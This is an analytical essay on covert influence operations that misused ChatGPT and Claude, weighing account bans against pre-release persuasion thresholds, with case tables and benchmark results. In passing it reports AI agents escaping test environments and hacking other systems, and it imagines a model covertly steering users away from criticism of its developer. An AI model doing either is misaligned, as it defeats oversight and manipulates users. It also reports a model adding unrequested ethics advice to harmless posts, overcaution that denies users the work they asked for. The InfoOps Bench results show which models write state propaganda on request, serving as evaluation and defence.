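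The same problem makes it hard to tell who ran Dark Clark. The operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Researchers had previously linked both to the Company (also called Politology), the network supervised by Russian foreign intelligence. Dark Clark may have belonged to the Company, or its operators may have been taking credit for someone else's work. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, which fits either explanation.

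OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both. But BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* said the researchers had found Politology responsible, which goes further than the evidence allows.

### Bogus Bylines: articles that landed and comments that didn't

The Iranian operation in the same report invented journalists instead of an institute. Its operators used seven false identities to offer online publications English-language articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They wrote long drafts, had ChatGPT improve them, and also used it to write the emails pitching the articles to editors.

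OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is about six a month, or slightly less than one per invented journalist, which a small group of real freelancers could easily have written. The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized and covered international affairs, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers.

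Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays NPR's finding that the outlets included Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. OpenAI named none of the publications, so its count is difficult to check, and readers of the other outlets have no easy way to learn that they may have read work by an invented journalist. Outside investigators did name the outlets that published Dr Godsin, who was also fictitious, and some of those outlets took the articles down.

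The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments on political subjects in English and Persian. OpenAI found that the comments received few likes, views or replies. OpenAI usually gives an operation a single rating, but here it rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The separate ratings were useful because an overall Four would have hidden the comments' failure.

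OpenAI has observed that operations reach further when real outlets publish their material than when they rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the scale puts an operation in Category 4 for media pickup, however few people read the article, so the result is partly true by definition.

OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for a client, but it could not identify the firm. If OpenAI was right, a list of published articles would have been valuable to the operators even if nobody read the articles, because they could show the list to the client. The operators also used ChatGPT for internal reports.

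### Did the models make the difference?

OpenAI wrote that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill of Clemson University saw a larger role for the model in the Iranian case. He told NPR that it had helped the operators write text that "looked and felt and read authentic", to the point that legitimate outlets published it, as Bot Mutiny reported.

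These comments suggest two readings of the cases. One is that the models' capabilities contributed little to the highest rating OpenAI had ever given. The other is that better language got fake journalists into real publications.

The Lima hoax is good evidence for the first reading. The operators needed an official-looking address, an instruction schools would accept, and an understanding of why Bandera would upset people in Poland. The email only had to read like a routine order from an education office. A far more persuasive model could hardly have improved it, because the schools were presumably obeying an authority rather than weighing an argument. Nimmo's examples also include operations that reached Categories Five and Six before chatbots were available.

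The operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write the internal reports. The reports may have helped the operators keep their funding, particularly since they were exaggerated. Lautman joked that Russian propagandists had found AI could help them impress their bosses. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content, and the center's human staff appear to have done most of its research.

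However, the forged documents and audio scripts were campaign content, and some of them circulated. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate and edit. For Russian speakers managing a campaign in several Spanish-speaking countries, this could have saved a good deal of time or replaced a translator without affecting the rating. OpenAI's records also cover only its own models. An investigation of the Company had found that it paid for Claude as well as ChatGPT, although nobody has established that those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. The first reading is therefore probably right about the Category Five rating, but it is less certain that AI did little for the operation as a whole.

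The first argument for the second reading is that an editor may reject a clumsy article from a stranger, whereas a comment on X needs no one's approval. The Iranian operators prompted mainly in Persian and wanted to publish long articles in English, so polishing their drafts could have determined whether editors accepted them. The pitches mattered too, because an editor reads the pitch first.

In May 2024, KQED reported that Nimmo, discussing OpenAI's first influence report, saw AI as useful for volume and translation but not for the main challenge, distribution. He stressed that operators had to get content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". But when an editor controls the distribution, better English can help operators do that.

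But fluent language can't explain every placement. Daily Kos does not review community posts before publication, so the invented journalist who posted there had no editor to convince. Other outlets may have accepted the articles because they agreed with their politics, needed free material, or wanted anything on a major conflict. Once an outlet had published one article under a false name, the next was probably easier to place.

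The failed comments came from the same operators using the same company's models, so access to fluent text was clearly not enough to attract attention. But the comments were much shorter than the articles and nobody had to approve them, so they can't show how much the language helped the articles get past editors.

A better test would compare pitches that succeeded with those that failed, or articles from before and after the operators started using ChatGPT. Researchers could also send each editor either a polished or an unpolished version of the same harmless article, chosen at random, and compare acceptance rates. Linvill's explanation is plausible for the outlets that reviewed what they published, but without such a comparison the size of the effect is unknown.

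The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. Correcting someone's English makes work easier, as OpenAI put it. This is a convenience for an organisation that already employs good English writers, but it may be what makes publication possible for one that doesn't. The Iranian drafts might show which description fits, because OpenAI could see how much ChatGPT had to change.

Even if Linvill is right, a persuasion threshold would probably not have stopped Bogus Bylines. The 2023 framework let OpenAI release a model as persuasive as a typical op-ed, and polishing articles for small publications doesn't require a stronger one. The old threshold might have mattered if a much stronger model had made the articles unusually persuasive, but nobody has measured how the nearly 100 articles affected readers.

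## Developers and laws that still test persuasion before release

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold, Google DeepMind (2025) announced one in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. European law now requires OpenAI to assess the same risk, whatever its own framework covers.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

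Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a critical capability level for manipulation. Google uses this term for the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and if these changes are likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

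This definition requires a systematic effect, which excludes a chatbot that talks one user into a bad investment, and severe harm, which excludes one that reliably changes people's taste in films. Google does not name the high-stakes contexts in the framework or put a figure on severe harm, so outsiders could not use the definition to classify a model themselves. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially as research develops.

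Google tests a new frontier model against the level before its first external release, though it can make an exception for small, low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable. Because a model might cross the level between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches this threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the level and the risk acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

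If a model reaches the level itself, Google must develop safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its use, verifying users and banning accounts. Staff also write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before external release. Meanwhile, Google can keep developing the model and using it internally. The reviewers may conclude that releasing the model would add little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protection. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If several developers reached the manipulation level at about the same time, the least careful could lower the standard for the rest.

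Google also recommends protecting the weights of such a model against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It doesn't recommend stronger protection, on the grounds that manipulation would do harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This is a weak point in the recommendation, since states are behind many of the operations in disruption reports and would have good reason to steal a highly manipulative model.

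Google lists account bans among its safeguards and may revise a safety case in response to incidents it discovers after release. It therefore uses enforcement alongside a threshold, as OpenAI did until April 2025.

### How Google tests Gemini

When Google introduced the level, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described the method the following March. Researchers first record participants' views on a subject, then randomly assign each participant to one of three conditions. In one, the participant doesn't talk to an AI. In the other two, the participant talks to a model that tries to move them towards a particular view, and the researchers explicitly tell the model to use manipulative tactics in only one of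 these. Afterwards, the researchers measure participants' views again, give them a chance to act on those views, and explain what the experiment was about.

Suppose participants have to divide some money between two funds, and the model's goal is to promote the riskier one. If participants who talked to the model put more into that fund than those who did not, the model has changed what people do as well as what they say. Google calls this effect efficacy. Researchers can also read the conversations and count how often the model used a manipulative tactic, such as playing on fear, which Google calls propensity. A model can use such tactics constantly without persuading anyone.

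The studies involved more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google tested, could change people's beliefs and behaviour when instructed to manipulate them. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Manipulation was also one of the four main risks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Reaching that level therefore requires much more than changing some people's minds in an experiment.

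Google has continued to publish on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a 15-page section on manipulation, longer than its sections on cybersecurity or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It includes an assessment against the critical level and testing by independent outsiders. A long section is not necessarily rigorous, but OpenAI publishes no comparable assessment for its models. Google's report also covers how well its safeguards resist misuse for hacking and weapons, but has no equivalent section for manipulation. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, Google would also have to show that those safeguards work.

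### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. In July 2025, the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

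The Code's definition of manipulation covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations in which people can't tell they are being influenced. The definition is broader than Google's level, which concerns people who interact with the model directly. A model that writes a million deceptive posts for other people to read could fall under the Code without reaching Google's level.

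Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, work out how it could cause each kind of harm, and decide whether the risks are acceptable, using measurable capability tiers set in advance. It also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory can decide to release the model without the Commission's approval. It also chooses the tests, which can range from automated questions to a study with human participants.

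Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act if they offer sufficiently powerful models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems.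 The Commission has yet to show how strictly it will apply the manipulation duty.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It defines those risks by deaths, injuries and property damage, much as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, so election interference doesn't easily fit either definition.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic meet the duty

OpenAI handles this duty through its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets no capability tier for manipulation and favours monitoring over testing before release.

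OpenAI's approach fits poorly with the Code, which calls for measurable tiers for each of the four named risks and treats monitoring as an addition to evaluation. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the science is immature and that the Code leaves developers some choice of method, though Google also considers the science immature and still set a provisional level and tested its models against it. The Commission can now ask OpenAI for any evaluations it has done, so it may learn how persuasive OpenAI's recent models are even if the public does not.

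Anthropic also signed the Code, but its own policy differed from those of both companies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but wrote that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. This position was consistent, since Anthropic had no persuasion threshold to remove. It had done some testing, though, and reported in April 2024 that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those written by people.

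Anthropic's rules now treat persuasion mainly as a matter of conduct. Its usage policy prohibits influence operations, and investigators enforce the ban. The constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude also bars Claude from manipulating people, but that rule mostly covers how Claude treats the person it is talking to. If an operator asks for a persuasive article under an invented byline, writing it wouldn't manipulate the operator, so whether Claude should refuse depends on other grounds, such as the harm to readers.

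### AI against expert persuaders

A threshold matters mainly if persuasive ability is still improving. In July 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described a Chinese assessment of frontier models, with about 9,000 participants, in which more capable models were generally more persuasive.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In their study, AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is especially useful because it measures behaviour, and people have less reason to give away their own money to please an experimenter than to say they support a charity.

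In 2024, GPT-4o was less persuasive in conversation than human persuaders. An AI that beats debate champions would be well past OpenAI's old Medium level, but it is unclear whether it would reach High, which OpenAI never defined clearly. If OpenAI had kept the threshold, it would at least have had to decide whether a model with results like these reached High. The experiment therefore weakens the argument that OpenAI could safely remove persuasion from the framework because models had only reached Medium.

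Five months later, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) pointed to a limit. In an experiment with 3,160 people, one chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

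People who know they are in a debate pay attention to the arguments and answer them, so the chatbot can address their particular objections. Someone who mentions taxes while asking for help with a budget may barely notice a slanted sentence in the reply. The covert chatbot also had to wait for the topic to come up. Its weak result is therefore stronger evidence against slow, hidden persuasion through an ordinary assistant than against the model's persuasive ability.

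A small effect could still matter if the chatbot had enough users. If 10 million voters used one and it changed the position of 1% of them on a policy, 100,000 people would change position. But this would require control over how the chatbot answers everyone. An outside operator with a ChatGPT account has no such control, so account bans would not address this danger. Testing how the company's own chatbot behaves would be more relevant.

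### A conversation is not a campaign

The strongest results in these experiments came from conversations between one person and one AI, but operators in the disruption reports seldom used models that way. High Five posted short comments in bulk, No Bell placed articles in newspapers, and the operators of Dark Clark mostly wrote reports for a superior. In each case, the model's text went to an operator, who decided what to do with it.

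Conversation tests are limited in what they can predict because researchers recruit the participants and give them a reason to keep talking, while a covert operator has to find people who will answer a stranger. If an operator's bots write to 10,000 people and 1% of them stay for a full conversation, the bots will have 100 conversations. Even if a fifth of those people changed their minds, the operation would have persuaded only 20. That is a better result than a High Five comment with no likes, but it would be very unlikely to sway an election.

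The tests are still useful despite the mismatch. Anthropic's for-hire case and A2Z both involved personas that replied to real users, and the operators of VAGue Focus drafted private messages. These operations could come closer to the experimental conditions if they automated whole conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the model might be more persuasive than the people it replaced. Because AI conversations are cheap, an operator could also accept a very low response rate. A pre-release test can warn of this risk before any operator automates conversations this way.

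A developer could also test persuasive posts and articles, as OpenAI once did. That would be closer to the reported operations, but it would not show whether an operator could get anyone to read the material.

### InfoOps Bench: will the model do the work?

Another kind of test avoids this problem by measuring whether a model will help an operator at all. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested how often models agree to write social media posts that promote claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. They work at pattrn.ai, which monitors those sources. They tested models that were already available, but a developer could run the same test before release, without recruiting human participants.

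Each week, the system collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts linked to the three governments. It extracts specific claims, removes duplicates, and has a language model rate how harmful each would be if it were false and many people believed it. Another model fact-checks them, and the benchmark leaves out true claims. It then samples 50 of the remaining high-harm claims. New claims arrive every week, so a developer can't simply train a model to refuse a fixed list.

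The researchers ask the model for a post about each claim in four ways, ranging from a plain request to one that casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None of the requests mentions propaganda or the claim's source. A judge model classifies each reply by whether it repeats the claim as given, makes it more harmful, or removes most of the harmful content. Only the first two count as compliance. These judgments matched those of human reviewers 92.3% of the time.

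In July 2026, Quelle and colleagues published results for 17 models from eight providers. They also tested the models on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 well-founded claims critical of China.

| Model | Complied with operation claims | Made the claim more harmful | Complied with uncontroversial claims | Complied with claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% | 55% |
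| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% | 98% |

Models from different companies differed much more than big and small models from the same company. Mistral's three models all complied at least 87% of the time and often invented details that made a claim worse. One added an accusation about weaponising deadly pathogens. A Mistral model also served as the judge, so bias towards its own family is unlikely to explain the results.

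The two extra tests are needed to interpret the main score. Claude Haiku's low compliance partly reflects general caution, because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics even to posts about harmless facts, and the judge counted this as weakening the claim. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash would write about ordinary politics but were much less likely to criticise China, so their refusals may reflect political censorship more than safety. GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but in 35.4% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful.

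The plain request got the highest compliance overall, so an operator would not usually need to disguise a request. An operator can also try again after a refusal. If a model complied with 9% of requests and each attempt were independent, an operator would need about 11 attempts on average for each usable post. A model may instead refuse the same claim every time, but the operator can switch to another claim or another model. The failed attempts would give investigators more prompts to notice, though.

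An earlier test showed that a company's threshold is a poor guide to its models' willingness to help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation when asked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak. Google was the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold in its framework, but Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it, so the framework did not require extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse even though they had no such threshold.

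Quelle and colleagues tested only English, and they measured models' willingness to help, not whether the posts would change anyone's mind. The benchmark also filters out true claims, which excludes some of what operators ask for. Data Center Bandwagon's comments about electricity prices, for example, drew on a newspaper's reporting, so a model could pass the benchmark every week and still write them.

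## What each instrument caught and missed across the cases

By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations, by its own count as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The table sorts 29 of them by report and by how they mainly reached people. The number after each name is its Breakout rating, "none" means OpenAI did not rate the operation, and a question mark means the rating is unconfirmed. The table omits two entries from October 2024, a gambling spam network and the hoax about a Russian troll, because neither was a campaign to sway opinion with OpenAI's models.

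| Report | Mainly social media accounts and the operators' own sites | Mainly real news outlets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar 1; Doppelganger 2; Spamouflage 2; IUVM 2; Zero Zeno 2 | |
| October 2024 | Stop News 2 (at first 3); A2Z 2; Storm-2035 2; Rwandan network 2; Corrupt Comment ?; Tort Report ? | |
| February 2025 | Ghanaian election network 2; Iranian accounts ? | Sponsored Discontent 4 |
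| June 2025 | High Five 2; VAGue Focus 2; Sneer Review ?; a Russian operation ?; an Iranian operation ? | |
| October 2025 | Nine–emdash Line 2; Stop News again 2 | |
| February 2026 | Fish Food 3; China's "cyber special operations" none | Trolling Stone 4; No Bell 4 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs 1; Data Center Bandwagon none | |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute 3 | |
| October 2026 | | Dark Clark 5; Bogus Bylines 4 (its comments 2) |

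All five operations that relied on real outlets scored Four or Five, partly because of how the scale is defined. None of the other 16 operations with a known rating scored above Three.

The rise in ratings over time is more surprising. Only one of the 14 operations with known ratings that OpenAI first reported in 2024 and 2025, Sponsored Discontent, ended up above Two, compared with six of the seven it rated in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, wrote that few campaigns rise above a One or Two, which describes the first two years much better than the third. The operations with unconfirmed ratings are all from the earlier period, but probably few of them succeeded. KPBS (2025) reported Ben Nimmo as saying that OpenAI had mostly stopped the June 2025 cases early, before they reached large audiences of real people.

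Operators may have become better at getting into the press. OpenAI also now publishes fewer cases at a time and may be picking the more interesting ones. Better models are a weaker explanation, because the operators of Dark Clark, the highest-rated case, used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports.

### Five conditions for relying on bans

For enforcement to do a release gate's job, it would have to meet five conditions, and the cases give a mixed result on each.

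| Condition | Cases that met it | Cases that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators can see the misuse | Sponsored Discontent; Dark Clark | The campaign against Sanae Takaichi |
| They catch it before serious harm | Zero Zeno's work on the Indian elections | Dark Clark; Bogus Bylines |
| Someone can reverse the harm | No Bell, in part | China's harassment of dissidents, if the operators' claims are true |
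| A ban stops the actor | A2Z, for less than three months | Stop News; Nine–emdash Line |
| Outsiders can check the result | Data Center Bandwagon's posts; the Burke Institute's copied articles | VAGue Focus's private messages; the outlets used by Bogus Bylines |

Enforcement is best at making operations visible, and it produced two findings that no test before release could have. According to Axios, OpenAI said it could not have connected Sponsored Discontent's tweets with its web articles without seeing how the operators used AI. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that in the Dark Clark case, the operators' updates to their bosses revealed more about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

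But investigators can see a request without recognising it as misuse. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI placed a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. OpenAI often needs a lead from outside. Its *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) says the investigation began with clues in a Meta report. When Stop News returned with an AI newsreader made with another company's tool, OpenAI could not identify the tool.

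### Time to disruption

OpenAI's speed varied enormously.

| Operation | First known activity | End point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Zeno | Start of its work on the Indian elections, 2024 | Disruption | Under 24 hours |
| Trolling Stone | Facebook Pages registered, October 2025 | Report, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Fish Food | Comments generated to promote an article, August 2025 | Report, February 2026 | About 6 months |
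| Dark Clark | False story about Ecuador, by March 2026 | Report, October 2026 | About 7 months |
| Stop News, after its first ban | Newsreader video, January 2025 | Report, October 2025 | About 9 months |
| Bogus Bylines | First known article, July 2025 | Report, October 2026 | About 15 months |
| International Burke Institute | Website registered, February 2025 | Report, August 2026 | About 18 months |

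These gaps are rough. All except Zero Zeno's are measured to the month of the report, although the bans came earlier. The starting points are also uncertain. Registering a website is not yet misuse of ChatGPT, and the earliest Burke Institute articles that OpenAI sampled were from September 2025. Counting from those articles would cut the institute's gap to 11 months. But an operation may have been active long before anyone noticed it.

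Fifteen months is a fair estimate of how long Bogus Bylines lasted, because its articles were still appearing in October 2026. Either the ban came very late or the operators kept publishing without ChatGPT, and enforcement looks weak in both cases.

Public warnings can come even later. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disabled accounts that used Claude to produce content for Russian state media, including invented claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 parliamentary elections (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Anthropic may have banned the accounts long before the announcement, but Moldovan voters would have needed the warning a year earlier.

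During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the Dark Clark operation released a fake recording of an employee at the state water company claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reported that the government issued a denial. There is no evidence that anyone panicked, but a rumour of that kind does its damage within hours, and OpenAI published its report five months later.

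### Reversal, return and outside checks

Some harm fades on its own, as the opinion shifts in the GPT-4o experiment mostly did, but actions are harder to reverse. In the No Bell case, a newspaper's retraction could not undo the YouTube video that repeated the false claim. If a dissident stops posting after months of abuse, banning one of the people who documented the abuse doesn't get the dissident to start again.

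Bans rarely seem to end an operation. Stop News was publishing again within about three months of OpenAI's October 2024 report. But OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) notes that VIGINUM, the French agency, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. Exposure apparently made the operators change their methods, which was a setback even though they carried on.

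Other operators plan for bans. The team behind Data Center Bandwagon uploaded a work report that recommended creating backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate, so that platforms would not notice the coordination. One X account that posted a cartoon for Tech and Tariffs had also posted images of President Marcos that Nine–emdash Line's accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI considered this too little evidence to connect the two operations. If they were connected, the 2025 ban interrupted the activity but did not end it.

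Many of the 29 operations have not visibly returned. Some may have ended, and others may have moved to an open-weight model, where OpenAI can't see them. The public record looks the same in both cases.

Outside checks have worked well when an operation left public traces, as Stop News and the Burke Institute did. Outsiders cannot examine private messages. They also cannot confirm a ban, because only OpenAI knows which accounts it closed and whether the same people opened new ones.

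### How many operations did OpenAI miss?

The thirty known cases are not enough to estimate how many operations used OpenAI's models, because the total depends on the share that investigators detect. At a detection rate of 90%, there would be about 33 operations, and OpenAI would have missed three. At 50% there would be 60, and at 10% there would be 300, of which it would have missed 270. These rates are only illustrations, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the real one, and OpenAI may not know it either. The totals also exclude operations that didn't use its models.

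The missing cases may also differ from the known ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 operations have hardly any audience and the other 20 have a large one.

| What investigators tend to notice | Small operations found | Large operations found | Large ones as a share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy operators, who also tend to have small audiences | 24 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 8% |
| Conspicuous campaigns, which also tend to have large audiences | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 56% |

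The true share in this invented example is 20%, so the first record understates how successful influence operations are and the second greatly overstates it.

OpenAI's cases suggest that both biases exist. Bad Grammar was a very clumsy operation that posted the model's refusals as comments, while leads from Meta favour operations that are already visible on a large platform. The rise in ratings in 2026 could therefore come partly from a change in what OpenAI notices, even if the operations have hardly changed.

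Companies could estimate the total by comparing their lists, the way biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose Meta independently found 20 operations that used ChatGPT, and ten of them were already among OpenAI's 30. That would suggest OpenAI finds about half of these operations, so the total would be about 60. In practice the companies tip each other off, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

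OpenAI could estimate its detection rate more directly by hiring people to run mock operations on ChatGPT, without telling its investigators, and counting how many the investigators catch. Professional operators might be harder to catch than hired testers, but the estimate would still be much better than none.

### Would a persuasion threshold have stopped these operations?

A persuasion capability threshold would almost certainly not have stopped these operations at any level a developer could plausibly have chosen. OpenAI's old High threshold stopped none of them while it was in force, because no released model had reached it. A Medium threshold would have blocked the release of GPT-4o, but the operators mostly translated, edited and wrote short posts, which weaker models can also do. The Russian site DC Weekly, for example, apparently used GPT-3. To deny operators this kind of help, OpenAI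 would have had to withhold nearly every useful chatbot.

Another problem with capability thresholds is that holding back a new model denies operators only what it adds to models already released. If OpenAI had held back a very persuasive model in 2026, the Bogus Bylines operators could have kept polishing their articles with an older one.

That addition might matter for the few operations that dealt with people one at a time, such as A2Z and VAGue Focus, but neither had much visible success.

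The threshold might also have helped indirectly, if OpenAI had needed better monitoring to lower a High model's score. This is speculative, because the 2023 framework set no standard for how many operations the monitoring should catch.

A gate could measure a model's ability to run an influence campaign, which is more relevant than its persuasiveness. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told Drozdiak that the real concern was how easily AI agents could run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution. Data Center Bandwagon's operators had already asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Before release, a developer could test whether a model can keep 50 fake accounts running for a month on a simulated network, which even a mediocre persuader could do very well.

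### Harms with no user to ban

Enforcement depends on an account holder doing something wrong, which is not always the case. A July 2026 report from the British think tank Demos found that Russian actors had targeted AI chatbots. Researchers at CASM Technology got chatbots to cite a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, according to Drozdiak. Banning users would not have helped here or with the false video about James Talarico.

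A model could also manipulate people without anyone asking it to. Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to steer users away from criticism of its developer, and it does this a little in millions of conversations. Investigators would have no VPN or prompt in the wrong language to notice, and the only accounts involved would belong to the victims.

The developer would have to look for this by testing the model before release and studying samples of its conversations afterwards. The test would need to measure what the model does without being asked, as well as how persuasive it can be. The covert chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that the effect on each person would be small, but a popular chatbot has many users.

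The same gap appears if a company slants its own chatbot deliberately. Its investigators would then have to expose their employer.

### The arguments for bans, gates or both

The best argument for replacing the threshold with enforcement starts with the fact that these operations asked the models for ordinary help, which millions of honest users also want. They differed from those users in their false identities and hidden sponsors, some of which an investigator can find but testing the model can't reveal. Account bans also target the people responsible, whereas withholding a model would hurt translators and teachers too. And withholding a model at one company does little when an operator can download a capable one from another.

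Most of this is right, and it explains why OpenAI needs investigators. But showing that a threshold would have been bad at the investigators' work doesn't show that investigators can replace a threshold, and their record on timing and on stopping the actor is poor. Downloadable models also weaken bans at least as much as they weaken gates, because a developer can still decide not to publish an open-weight model but can't ban anyone from using it after it is published.

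Someone who wants to keep a gate can therefore accept that it would have had no effect on the operations so far. The gate is for models that don't exist yet or that a company has only just built, and the record of operations that used weaker models can't show that these new models would be safe. By June 2026, AI was beating debate champions at persuasion. If one operator can run a million good conversations at once, a ban after four months comes too late, and a company has to decide what it will do about such a model before commercial pressure determines the decision.

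Nobody knows where to set the threshold for persuasion, and the ones OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written are vague. If the threshold is too high, no model ever reaches it and it has no effect, but if it is too low, the company withholds models that are good at explaining vaccines or encouraging people to quit smoking, because harmful persuasion uses the same skill.

These are good reasons to treat any particular threshold as provisional, but weaker reasons not to measure at all, since a company that stops testing won't learn where the threshold should be.

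Using persuasion tests and investigations of misuse together avoids the worst weakness of each. Tests can warn of a more persuasive model before any operator has it, and can look for manipulation that no user requested. Investigators can find forged emails and invented journalists, which those tests would miss. Their findings can also improve the tests, for example by showing that operators want help with pitching editors more than with debating strangers. OpenAI already combines testing and investigation for hacking.

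One objection to combining persuasion tests with investigations is that two weak controls can look stronger together than they are. A company could announce that its model had passed a persuasion test and that its investigators were looking for influence operations, even if the test had no clear failing score and nobody had measured how much the investigators miss. Persuasion studies with thousands of people also take time and money that could go toward more investigators, who have at least caught real operations.

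The objection is strongest if the two controls stay separate. OpenAI's rules for biology suggest a way to connect them, since they require the company to justify its monitoring before relying on it. For persuasion, a developer could require its investigators to catch a set share of mock operations before it releases a markedly more persuasive model. This would give the investigators a standard they could fail to meet, though it would not stop anyone who uses a local copy of Qwen.
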